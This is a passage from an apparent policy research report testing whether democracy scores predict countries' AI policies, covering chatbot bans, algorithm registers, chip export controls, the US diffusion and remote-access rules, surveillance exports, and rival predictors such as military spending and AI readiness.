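| Italy | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data | Privacy, after answers the regulator found inadequate |
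| South Korea | DeepSeek, February 2025 | Secured a halt to new downloads for about two months | Privacy |
| Australia | DeepSeek, February 2025 | Banned it from federal government devices | Security |
| Taiwan | DeepSeek, early 2025 | Banned it from government agencies | Information security |

A dataset that recorded only whether a government had ever blocked a chatbot would group Italy with China, even though the measures differ in scope and in how a company can end them. The Australian and Taiwanese bans on DeepSeek apply to officials, and citizens can still use the app. Italy's privacy regulator let ChatGPT return after OpenAI changed its practices, and DeepSeek returned to South Korean app stores after it did the same, but changing its privacy policy would not get ChatGPT into China.

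Stated reasons are a weaker guide than these practical differences, because censors can give the same reasons. Chinese officials cited the protection of minors in a June 2025 draft regulation that lists "harmful" content for services to suppress, much of which conflicts with the Communist Party's account of itself. In April 2026 Turkey's parliament passed a bill, not yet in force by the end of May, that would use a government identity system to keep under-15s off social media. The bill would in effect tie every account to a real name in a country where people are routinely jailed for what they post.

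Open weights also limit what an app ban can achieve. The privacy objection to DeepSeek's app is that it sends people's data to China. A company that runs the same model on its own servers avoids that problem, so a country can ban the app and still allow the model. A researcher would have to record the two policies separately.

The evidence on access comes from individual cases, which suggest that a low democracy score makes political blocking more likely but a high score does not rule out temporary or partial bans.

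### Public registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish *algorithm registers*, which are public lists of the automated systems their agencies use. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024) counted these registers worldwide for the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly democratic governments. It included any online list that gave at least basic details of each system, such as its name, purpose and responsible agency. The count reached 79 by May 2024, of which 69 were active. The United States had 37, the Netherlands 14, France four and Colombia three. The search found none in Africa or Asia.

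Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena's list of registers allows a rough test, though they aimed only to map the registers, not to explain them. National or local governments had active registers in seven countries: Canada, Colombia, Finland, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. All seven were democracies when the map appeared and still are in V-Dem's classification for 2025.

| Regime type, 2025 | Countries | With an official register | Share |
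|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 87 | 7 | 8% |
| Autocracies | 92 | 0 | 0% |

If regime type made no difference, all seven countries with a register would be democracies only about one time in 180. This is the clearest link between democracy and any of the three kinds of openness, but it hardly helps a forecaster. Guessing that no country had a register would be right for 172 of 179 countries, and knowing the regime type would not change any guess, since 80 of the 87 democracies had none. Using separate rates for democracies and non-democracies as probabilities, instead of the overall rate, lowers the Brier score by about 4 per cent.

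Wealth could explain part of the pattern, since Colombia is the only one of the seven countries that is not rich. Singapore, a rich autocracy and a member of the partnership, had no register, which supports democracy as the explanation. But Japan, South Korea, Denmark and Sweden, all rich liberal democracies, had none either. Cities also copy one another. Four of the seven registers under construction belonged to a single project of Eurocities, a network of European cities. The search may have missed registers in languages that the researchers do not read.

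The number of registers in a country is even less informative than whether it has any. Federal bodies published 33 of the 37 American registers, largely because an executive order of December 2020 required each agency to list its uses of AI. The 33 lists therefore mostly reflect a single decision, and six of them contained no systems. The order also exempted classified and sensitive uses, so it did not cover much of the surveillance that people would most want to know about.

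The existence of a register is also a weak measure of how much the public learns. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena judged that very few of the registers disclose enough for anyone to evaluate the systems, and found no example with a risk or impact assessment. Britain's register gave 37 kinds of detail but covered only seven systems at the time. Colombia's ethics dashboard had been offline since May 2023 because the government had not renewed a software licence.

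Universities, civil society groups and companies also compile registers, and theirs were the only active ones in Argentina, Chile and New Zealand. Including them raises the total to ten countries, still all democracies. This fits the press-based account, since outsiders can list a government's systems only if they can question officials and publish the answers safely.

China's algorithm register had 394 entries by April 2024, but they come from companies, which must report the algorithms behind certain online services. The map shows no equivalent list of the systems that Chinese officials use.

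## Export controls

Few countries have AI technology scarce enough to be worth withholding, so which states control AI exports depends first on their industry and only then on their politics.

### What states control, and which of them can

The most important controls cover chips. American rules rate a chip by its *total processing performance*, its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its rating is about 15,800. The strictest controls apply from a rating of 4,800, or from a lower rating for chips that pack their performance into a small area.

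States also control the machines and materials that chipmakers need. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. It has since extended them to remote computing, in which a foreign customer rents chips in a data centre instead of buying them. In January 2025 it also added some model weights. Surveillance software comes under a separate, older system, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states agree on lists of military goods and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

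| Government | What it controls access to | First major control on chips or their inputs since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, design software, some chip-making tools | Chips and tools for China, October 2022 |
| Japan | Chip-making tools and materials | 23 types of tool, July 2023 |
| China | Gallium, germanium, rare earths | Licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 |
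| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Licences for advanced machines, September 2023 |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Licences for sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, June 2025 |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | No comparable measure by early 2025 |

All of these governments except China's are democracies, but the apparent effect of democracy comes from where the industry is, and most of that industry developed in rich countries allied with the United States. Four of the world's democracies and one of its autocracies have adopted one of these controls. Since there are about as many autocracies as democracies, comparing all countries would make democracies look about four times as likely to do so. But among states that hold a bottleneck, four of the five democracies and the only autocracy have acted.

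Countries also differ in their legal powers. The United States claims authority over many goods made abroad with American technology, under its *foreign direct product rule*, and keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that allies often have no equivalent of either tool but can generally introduce some controls on chips and related equipment. It concluded that missing legal powers only partly explain why allies' controls differ from American ones, and that enforcement capacity and willingness also matter.

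### Which states adopt controls

A democracy score does not explain that willingness. The United States and South Korea both scored 83 in *Freedom in the World* for 2022, yet the United States adopted the first and broadest controls that October, while South Korea did the least of the six. Japan and the Netherlands, which scored much higher, followed the United States within a year, but they did so after months of American pressure, so their decisions were not independent of Washington's.

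South Korea sells many of its memory chips to China and depends on the United States for its defence, so it has reasons to avoid choosing between them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states" that delay commitments and align selectively to keep access to both powers. V-Dem rates South Korea a liberal democracy and the other two autocracies. Tran's case studies suggest that a state's position between its two main partners can lead to similar behaviour under different political systems, though the studies do not test the effect of regime type.

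*Putting Reins on the Dragon* (West, 2007) recounts that China regularly defied international efforts to control strategic exports before 1992, then began to modernise its own controls and bring them closer to international practice. China was an autocracy throughout, so regime type cannot explain the change, and the case is evidence against the idea that only democracies build serious controls.

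China's motives have since shifted. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reports that since 2020 the Chinese government has strengthened its export controls and used them to retaliate and coerce, mainly in response to the United States. In December 2024, China banned sales of gallium and germanium to American buyers the day after the United States tightened its chip rules. In November 2025, during a trade truce, China suspended some of its newest controls for a year. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, records that the United States also suspended a rule for a year. That rule had extended American restrictions to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists. Each government's last move would have been a better predictor of the other's next control than the other's democracy score.

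Weapons controls allow a test across many more countries. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to control trade in goods that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Compliance varies widely. *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* reports that states worldwide had carried out fewer than half of their obligations, and that few researchers had asked why some did better than others.

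Statistical work has found that compliance is strongly linked to the rule of law and to how well a country's neighbours comply. The same models included political competition, which is closer to the core of a democracy score, but it was not a strong predictor. Other work has found a significant link with domestic politics more broadly. The LDI would pick up some of the rule-of-law effect through its liberal component. But the rule of law is also closely related to state capacity, and a country needs customs officers and prosecutors to enforce export controls whatever its form of government.

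Capacity isn't the whole explanation either. The American government trains officials in poorer countries to run export controls, and *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* argues that this training accounts for only part of the variation. All of this research concerns weapons, and most of the countries it covers have no AI chips or chip-making tools to control, so it is at best indirect evidence about AI.

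### Eighteen trusted destinations

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) is the best test of how a destination's democracy score affects its treatment. The rule sorted the world into three tiers and required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions.

Companies based in eighteen places could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The existing strict rules still applied to Macau and about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries in between. Each had a standard allocation of 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200 chips. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and a data centre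 operator that accepted strict security conditions could apply to buy more.

The text gives two criteria for a trusted destination. Its government must have measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and its companies must work in an environment that encourages them to use AI for the shared security interests of the United States and its partners. Democracy is not a criterion, although according to the preamble, misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide".

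The table sorts the eighteen by their *Freedom in the World* scores for 2023, the latest available when the rule appeared, and gives examples of countries with similar scores that the rule left in the middle tier.

| Score for 2023 | Trusted destinations | Examples left out |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden | Luxembourg, Portugal, Switzerland, Uruguay |
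| 85 to 94 | France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, United Kingdom | Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, Lithuania |
| 75 to 84 | South Korea | Poland, Romania |

All eighteen countries on the list are democracies, so a low score was a reliable sign that a country would be left off, but a high score was a much weaker sign that it would be included. Uruguay scored 96 and South Korea 83, but only South Korea made the list. V-Dem counted 90 democracies other than the United States in 2023, and only a fifth of them were on it.

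Alliances predict which countries are among the eighteen better than democracy scores do. Sixteen of the eighteen have a defence treaty with the United States, through NATO or a Pacific alliance, and the exceptions are Ireland and Taiwan. In all, 37 countries have such a treaty, not counting the 1947 Rio pact with Latin American states.

| Information used to forecast the list | Countries | Trusted | Share |
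|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Autocracy | 88 | 0 | 0% |
| Defence treaty with the United States | 37 | 16 | 43% |
| No defence treaty | 141 | 2 | 1% |

Giving each of the 178 countries the same 10 per cent chance of being trusted produces a Brier score of 0.091. Using separate rates for democracies and autocracies lowers the score to 0.081, an 11 per cent improvement. Using separate rates for allies and non-allies instead lowers it to 0.062, a 32 per cent improvement. Both improvements are overstated because neither was tested out of sample. Neither predictor would change a yes-or-no guess, since "not trusted" is the more likely answer in every group.

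Alliance membership only partly explains the tiers. Nineteen NATO members were in the middle tier, including all fourteen that had communist governments during the Cold War. Democracy scores help explain the placement of a few of them, such as Hungary and Türkiye, but not Portugal or Luxembourg. Economic size does not fully explain the tiers either, because Poland has a larger economy than Sweden or Ireland, which were in the top tier. The bureau may have been judging how well each country polices re-exports, as its first criterion suggests, but its assessments are not published in the rule.

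Regime type also explains little about which countries are in the bottom tier. Nearly all the embargoed countries are autocracies, but they make up only about a quarter of the world's autocracies. Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Egypt were in the middle tier with Portugal.

The list was a single decision by an outgoing US administration, so its 178 rows provide very little evidence about how democracies in general treat autocracies, though they show a lot about how Washington ranked its partners in January 2025.

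A researcher who coded policy from the legal text would have recorded a three-tier system for more than a year after the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. The department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would also rescind the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditor that November whether the announcement was itself a rule, which would have brought it under a law on congressional review. The eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exception for trusted destinations was still in the federal code in August 2026.

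### The Gulf and China

Once the tiers were gone, the administration decided large sales case by case. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements. Both countries are closed autocracies that score below 20 in *Freedom in the World*. They also have cheap energy, large sums to invest in American technology, and long security ties with Washington.

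Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the change covers the H200 and similar chips, and exporters must have the chips tested by a third party in the United States and certify that American customers have enough supply. The total computing power exported also cannot exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

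China's democracy scores were near the bottom of every index before and after this change, so they could not have predicted it and do not explain why the controls were strict in 2022 and looser in 2026. The conditions suggest that commercial interests and domestic supply had become more important relative to the aim of denying China computing power.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had avoided the limits on shipments by renting chips in other countries. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that whether they need a licence depends on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese. The guidance covered chips sold to such companies, but not chips that other owners rented to them.

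A rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, and the rule also covers operators that start serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already exceed the threshold for such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

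The rule also formally removed most of the January 2025 framework, including the control on model weights. For a while, then, American law restricted chip exports and, through the order to Anthropic that June, access to particular running models. Its only general control on weights was not enforced.

The part of the rule that caused the most protest requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) quotes the stated reason, an "unacceptable risk of diversion". V-Dem rates Brazil and Malaysia as democracies and Singapore as an autocracy. The rule also restored older licence requirements that cover most of the Gulf, so after November Brazil and Saudi Arabia formally faced similar restrictions.

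The four Asian countries all have a large data centre industry and Chinese customers. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the measure as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese companies had used. Brazil does not fit this pattern, and the rule does not explain its inclusion. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) names a data centre at the port of Pecém as the most likely reason. The data centre is being built for TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance.

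In its defence, Singapore's government called the country a "trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Good institutions may reduce smuggling, but trade hubs attract it for other reasons. Starks (2024), in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, built a dataset of more than 800 American export violations from 2007 to 2022 and found that economic globalisation and proximity affect how likely a country is to be involved in illegal transfers of dual-use goods. The evidence was mixed on whether membership of international export control groups makes a difference. The data cover only cases that the United States detected and published, so they partly reflect where American investigators looked.

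How well regime type predicts the November rule depends on which country counts as the target. If it is the country where the chips end up, the rule applies to both democracies and autocracies. If it is the home country of the company that uses them, nearly all the targets are autocracies, because nearly all arms-embargoed countries are. Even then, China accounts for most of the rule's practical effect, and the licences for the Gulf monarchies suggest that China's rivalry with the United States matters more than its regime type.

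### Surveillance exports and human rights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists protecting human rights and promoting democracy among the interests that American export controls should serve (CNAS, 2023). The Foreign Service Journal (2025) argues that such additions have not changed the main purpose of the controls since 1949, which is to keep a military advantage. When the government restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, it cited the surveillance of citizens as well as weapons design and military modernisation.

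Human rights should matter most for exports of surveillance tools, where the harm falls on the buyer's own citizens. In December 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative at the first Summit for Democracy. A voluntary code followed in March 2023. The 25 governments that endorsed it at its launch, including the United States, promised to consider human rights when reviewing exports of dual-use goods that could enable serious abuses.

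Almost all of the 25 governments that joined the initiative are democracies, but this is weak evidence that democracy causes governments to join. The initiative grew out of a meeting to which the White House had invited governments largely because they were democracies. Most democracies did not sign at the launch, including Israel, the main source of the spyware in Feldstein and Kot's inventory.

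Members have acted on the promise in different ways. An EU regulation that took effect in September 2021 lets national authorities require a licence for surveillance products that are not on any control list but might be used for internal repression. The United States has relied more on its Entity List. In 2019 it listed the Chinese camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii over abuses in Xinjiang. It added the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru in November 2021, a month before the initiative began. In 2023 it added four companies behind the Predator spyware, based in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. In 2024 it listed Sandvine, a Canadian-founded company that had sold internet-monitoring equipment to Egypt, but removed it later that year after the company promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries.

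Contrary to the usual expectation, many of the listed firms were in democracies. The American government listed them because of who their customers were and what those customers did. A test that used only the democracy score of each firm's home country would miss this, but one that used the score of the final customer's country might find a strong link between democracy scores and listings.

Nobody can run that second test properly yet. The code does not require governments to publish the licences they refuse, so outsiders see the listings and a few prosecutions but not the ordinary decisions. The best trade data, from Beraja and colleagues, predate the code.

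## When a state's score changes, does its AI policy follow?

Countries such as Sweden and Vietnam differ in wealth, size, history and alliances as well as in democracy, so any of these could explain why their AI policies differ. Comparing a country with itself a few years earlier removes most of these differences, since they change slowly. If democracy shapes AI policy, a country's AI policy should change after its score rises or falls.

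Checking whether a state's AI policy changes when its democracy score does is a harder test of the scores than comparing countries. A score that only separated rich, long-established democracies from poor autocracies could look useful across 179 countries and still fail this test. Fast-changing factors can still distort the results. Chatbots gave almost every government new reasons to act after 2022, and a new government can alter both a country's democracy and its AI policy within months.

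### American AI policy from 2023 to 2026

The United States is the natural main case because its scores on V-Dem's democracy indices fell more in 2025 than any other country's, and because most of the leading AI companies are American.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to The Conference Board, an American business research group, the order provided for developers to share model safety information with the government, directed agencies to study AI's risks, and included protections for workers and consumers. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records that President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

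Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), whose stated aim was AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the order gave senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. By the time the plan appeared that July, the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute but kept it open. In 2026 the government moved towards more control, with the June order to Anthropic and a process for reviewing new models before release.

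Chip policy took a similar course. The Commerce Department loosened its rules from May 2025 to January 2026 and tightened them in November 2026.

Surveillance policy changed less. In March 2024 Biden's budget office told agencies to test AI systems that could affect people's rights and to notify the people concerned. Trump's budget office replaced those instructions in April 2025 but kept some safeguards, including tests before use, for "high-impact" AI. Neither set of instructions covered national security systems. The government became more permissive on spyware. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024, the Biden White House paused it for review, and the Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025. In late 2026 the clearest new limits on surveillance came from the federal court rulings on licence-plate searches and face matches.

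The table lists the main decisions on safety and chips, with the year that V-Dem's newest published LDI described at the time.

| Date | Federal decision | Effect on AI companies | Newest LDI available |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | Stricter | 2022 |
| January 2025 | Three-tier chip rule, with a control on model weights | Stricter | 2023 |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order | Looser | 2023 |
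| May 2025 | Commerce Department abandons the chip tiers | Looser | 2024 |
| November 2025 | Approval of large chip sales to Emirati and Saudi companies | Looser | 2024 |
| December 2025 | Attempt to curb state AI laws | Looser | 2024 |
| January 2026 | Easier licensing for some chip sales to China | Looser | 2024 |
| June 2026 | Licence order to Anthropic; reviews of new models | Stricter | 2025 |
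| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Stricter | 2025 |

### Publication lag

V-Dem's scores describe a country as it stood on 31 December. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) dates the release of V-Dem's latest report to 17 March 2026. Each score remains the newest until the following March, so a forecaster's latest LDI is always between about two and a half and fourteen and a half months old. Other organisations take longer. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body in Stockholm, also rates democracies, and Common Dreams' *Report Finds Global Deterioration in Democracy* (2026) covered its account of the American decline only in mid-September.

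When Trump revoked the 2023 order, the newest LDI score was for the end of 2023. In the current dataset, the American LDI had risen since 2020 and the Freedom in the World score had held steady, so neither gave any reason to expect a break in policy. The 2024 scores, published a few weeks after the revocation, gave little warning of the later changes either. The LDI fell by less than the usual uncertainty around a score at that level, and the Freedom in the World score rose slightly. The large fall in the LDI became public almost fourteen months after the revocation.

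People who followed politics were much better able to predict that Trump would revoke Biden's executive order on AI. The law firm Wiley's alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) says the move "had been previewed for several months", and The Conference Board adds that Trump's team had signalled it during the transition.

Another kind of lag affects V-Dem's lists of countries that are becoming less democratic. Nord and colleagues look for small yearly falls in the EDI that add up to more than 0.1, and date the decline from its first year. By this method Britain's decline began in 2021 and Italy's in 2022, but neither appeared on the list until March 2026. A researcher who used today's list to "predict" British policy in 2022 would be using information that nobody had that year. A fair test also needs the scores as V-Dem first published them, before any revisions.

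### Whether the falling American score foretold policy

The election of November 2024 led to both the revocation and most of the fall in the score. Trump's government cancelled the AI order within hours of taking office, and its actions over the following year led V-Dem's experts to lower their ratings. A small part of the fall came before the revocation. Nord and colleagues suggest that Trump's threats against broadcasters during the 2024 campaign, among other events, probably lowered that year's rating for freedom of expression. Even so, the published score could not have helped anyone foresee the revocation.

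Chip rules loosened in 2025 as the score fell, but the score had not predicted the change. After the LDI reached its lowest level in sixty years, the same government imposed stricter controls in June and November 2026. If a weaker democracy led to looser AI policy, the loosening should have continued. The change of president does not explain the reversal either. A security problem seems to have prompted the June order, and Chinese companies' use of rented chips prompted the November rule.

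American presidents were already making federal AI policy largely without Congress when legislative constraints on the executive fell more than any other part of the LDI in 2025. Every decision in the table came from the executive branch, including those made in 2023 and in the last days of Biden's term, when V-Dem's experts still rated Congress's oversight much higher. The table therefore shows no shift toward presidents acting alone, which the falling score might have predicted.

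The paused spyware contract is the best evidence that AI policy follows a state's score, because the government relaxed a restriction on surveillance in the year the score fell sharply. But the agency had signed the contract under Biden, and a single contract cannot show a trend.

A second comparison is Trump's first term, when the US LDI fell from 0.85 to 0.73, according to Nord and colleagues. During those four years, the government restricted exports to the Chinese camera maker Hikvision over abuses in Xinjiang, and in December 2020 it ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Both steps are evidence against the idea that a falling score brings less concern for rights or less openness about AI.

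### South Korea, Britain and Italy

South Korea's score moved in the opposite direction. President Yoon Suk Yeol tried and failed to impose martial law in December 2024, and V-Dem lists the country among those that improved significantly in 2025. The National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act, which contains a binding safety rule, on 26 December 2024, three weeks after the martial law attempt and before the improvement began. Lawmakers had been debating earlier versions for years. The act took effect in January 2026, two months before the improved score became public.

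Britain and Italy are both newly on V-Dem's list of countries in decline, and their AI policies have diverged.

Nord and colleagues attribute Britain's decline largely to freedom of expression and the media. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but in late 2026 Britain still relied on existing regulators and voluntary testing, as it had under the Conservatives. London's police have expanded live facial recognition as the score has fallen, which fits the usual expectation about surveillance, but they began using it operationally in early 2020, before the decline started.

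Italy has become stricter with AI companies. Its privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025, and its parliament passed a national AI law in 2025. The EU's AI Act also applies there. Both countries' scores were falling, but that alone could not have predicted that only Italy would adopt binding AI rules.

### China's stable score and changing rules

China's LDI was 0.04 in 2025, and Nord and colleagues find no significant change over the previous ten years. In that time the government adopted rules on generative AI and labelling, tightened and then partly suspended its export controls, and began to discuss limits on the open models it had encouraged.

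A score that stays the same cannot explain any of these changes. A forecaster who relied on changes in the LDI would have predicted no new Chinese AI policy in any year. The score might help explain features of China's rules, such as their focus on political content, but that explanation again relies on comparing countries.

### What a panel study could detect

A *panel study* follows many countries over several years, which should give firmer results than a handful of cases. A simple version fits this equation:

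policy in country *i* in year *t* = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + β × (democracy score in the previous year) + error

The term *a*ᵢ accounts for everything about a country that stays constant, such as its legal tradition, and *b*ₜ accounts for whatever affects all countries in a given year, such as the arrival of chatbots. The coefficient β then measures how policy changes when a country's own score changes, so a country whose score barely moves adds almost nothing to the estimate.

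Most scores barely change. In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators note that the LDI of 175 of the 179 countries did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. Falls as large as the American one are rarer. V-Dem's data since 1789 include 36 larger one-year falls, a rate that implies only about one every four years across today's 179 countries. Nord and colleagues find six since 2000, five from military coups and one from a president's seizure of power in Tunisia. Only three of the six happened after 2017, in Myanmar, Burkina Faso and Tunisia, and none of those countries has a frontier AI industry. That leaves the United States in 2025 as the only fall of this size in a country with a frontier AI industry.

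A study could learn little from one year of changes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a fifth of countries have a binding AI rule, and a researcher compares the 4 countries whose LDI changed significantly with the 175 whose LDI did not. The researcher would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance threshold only if the share of countries with a rule differed between the groups by more than 50 percentage points. A drop that large is impossible from a starting rate of 20 per cent.

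Using ten years of changes would help. Between 2015 and 2025, the LDI fell substantially and significantly in 48 countries, rose in 15, and showed no such change in 116. With the same starting rate, comparing the 48 with the 116 could reliably detect a difference of about 19 points. A study of this size could therefore be expected to find an effect only if falling democracy prevented nearly all new AI rules. It would probably miss an effect half as large, so a null result would not show that democracy makes no difference.

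The AI Act would also distort a panel study that treated EU members as separate cases. Nord and colleagues count seven members among the 44 countries where democracy is now declining, so the study would show falling scores followed by some of the world's strictest AI rules.

Slow declines may still be better warnings than sudden ones, because forecasters have time to see them. Hungary's LDI has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, the largest drop in Nord and colleagues' ranking of the ten steepest such declines. V-Dem's published scores had shown the trend for years before Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches in March 2025 and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attend. Hungary's decline fits the usual expectation about surveillance but contradicts the one about safety rules, because the country is also bound by the AI Act.

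## Which measure does best, and against which rivals

Democracy scores rarely change much within one country, so most evidence on democracy and AI policy still comes from comparing countries. In those comparisons, the headline scores have rarely improved forecasts by much. They may combine too many conditions, only a few of which affect AI, or something else, such as wealth or military strength, may matter more.

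### Narrower measures of democracy

A court that can overrule the police directly affects surveillance, while the share of adults who may vote has almost no effect on it. A score for judicial and legislative checks might therefore predict limits on surveillance better than the LDI, which combines such checks with elections.

Narrower measures can rank the same country very differently. In Nord and colleagues' tables for 2025, the United States is 51st on the LDI but 20th on V-Dem's participatory component, which covers local government, referendums and civic groups. It is 94th on the egalitarian component, which covers how equally people enjoy rights and resources. On the liberal component it scores 0.75, just below Singapore's 0.77, although V-Dem classes Singapore as an autocracy and gives it an EDI of 0.43, compared with 0.74 for the United States. The two governments should therefore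 have similar AI policies if courts and predictable laws shape those policies, and different ones if elections do.

Research on UN weapons controls gives the clearest sign that a component can do better than a broader measure. It found that compliance was strongly linked to the rule of law but not to political competition. Studies of AI mostly could not make this comparison. Fatima and colleagues merged five closely correlated measures into one democracy factor, and Beraja and colleagues used a single Polity threshold.

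Across the ten states compared later in this section, the EDI and the liberal component have a correlation of 0.98. A regression that included both would have standard errors about five times as large as if the two were unrelated, so it would be hard to tell which of them mattered.

V-Dem's dataset also includes expert ratings of digital repression, such as how much governments filter the internet, shut it down or monitor social media. These ratings would probably correlate with AI surveillance better than any headline score, but partly because they measure the same thing. They would be a fair predictor only if they were made before the government bought its surveillance system, or if the outcome were something different, such as a ban on foreign chatbots.

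### Military spending, wealth and alliances

The strongest rival to democracy scores in the surveillance data is military spending. Feldstein found that 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets used AI surveillance in 2019, compared with 35 of the other 126 countries, or 28 per cent.

| Basis for guessing who used AI surveillance in 2019 | Correct guesses, of 176 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
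| Same guess for every country | 101 | 0.245 |
| Regime class | 102 | 0.242 |
| Whether the country is a top-50 military spender | 131 | 0.189 |

Knowing which states are big spenders lowers the Brier score by 23 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for knowing their regime class. Both figures are in-sample, but the gap is too large for overfitting to explain.

Military strength may not explain the pattern. Feldstein ranked countries by total military spending, so the top 50 are mostly countries with large economies. Large countries also have more cities and police forces that could buy a system, and his index records a "yes" if any of them does. If each city had a 5 per cent chance of buying one, a country with one city would have a 5 per cent chance of a "yes" and a country with 40 cities an 87 per cent chance, whatever their governments thought about security. Forecasters can still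 use the pattern, but it does not show that armies or foreign threats lead governments to watch their citizens.

Wealth seems to matter most among the poorest countries. Fewer than a quarter of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa used AI surveillance in 2019, which Feldstein attributed mainly to a lack of technology. The region had 18 of the 20 countries with the lowest rates of internet access. Above that income level, wealth seems to affect which supplier a country chooses more than whether it buys.

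The best predictor differs for other decisions. A defence treaty with the United States best predicts access to American chips, EU membership best predicts safety rules, and a domestic AI industry best predicts the ability to impose export controls.

These comparisons favour the rivals, because each rival was chosen as the best predictor of one decision after that decision was known, whereas a democracy score is tested on every decision. Someone who chose military spending in 2017 as the single predictor of AI policy would have done well on surveillance and probably badly on safety rules, since the United States and China have the two largest military budgets and neither has a national safety law like the EU's.

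### AI readiness

*AI readiness* is a country's stock of the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions needed to use AI. It is one of the closest available proxies for state capacity in this field. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, July 2026) examines how readiness varies around the world and whether it goes with good governance.

The main measure was the Government AI Readiness Index for 2023, which rates 193 governments from 0 to 100. Its four rivals were an IMF index of AI preparedness, a composite of figures from Stanford's AI Index, a UN index of online government services, and the number of broadband subscriptions. About 149 countries had data on all five.

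The measures agree closely. Correlations between the readiness index and the other four range from 0.74 to 0.89. Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently a set of measures captures one underlying quality, is 0.93 out of 1. Some of this agreement arises because several of the measures include the same things, such as internet infrastructure and education.

Countries that score higher on readiness also tend to be better governed. Those one standard deviation higher on readiness scored about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations higher on outcomes such as online government services, and the link remained after controls for income per person, population and region. In the simplest model, Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of 0.82 and say that readiness explains 82 per cent of the variation in online services. These figures are inconsistent, because squaring 0.82 gives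 67 per cent.

Online services also overlap with the readiness index, as the researchers acknowledge, so political stability is a cleaner comparison. It correlates with readiness at about 0.65, so the two share about 42 per cent of their variation.

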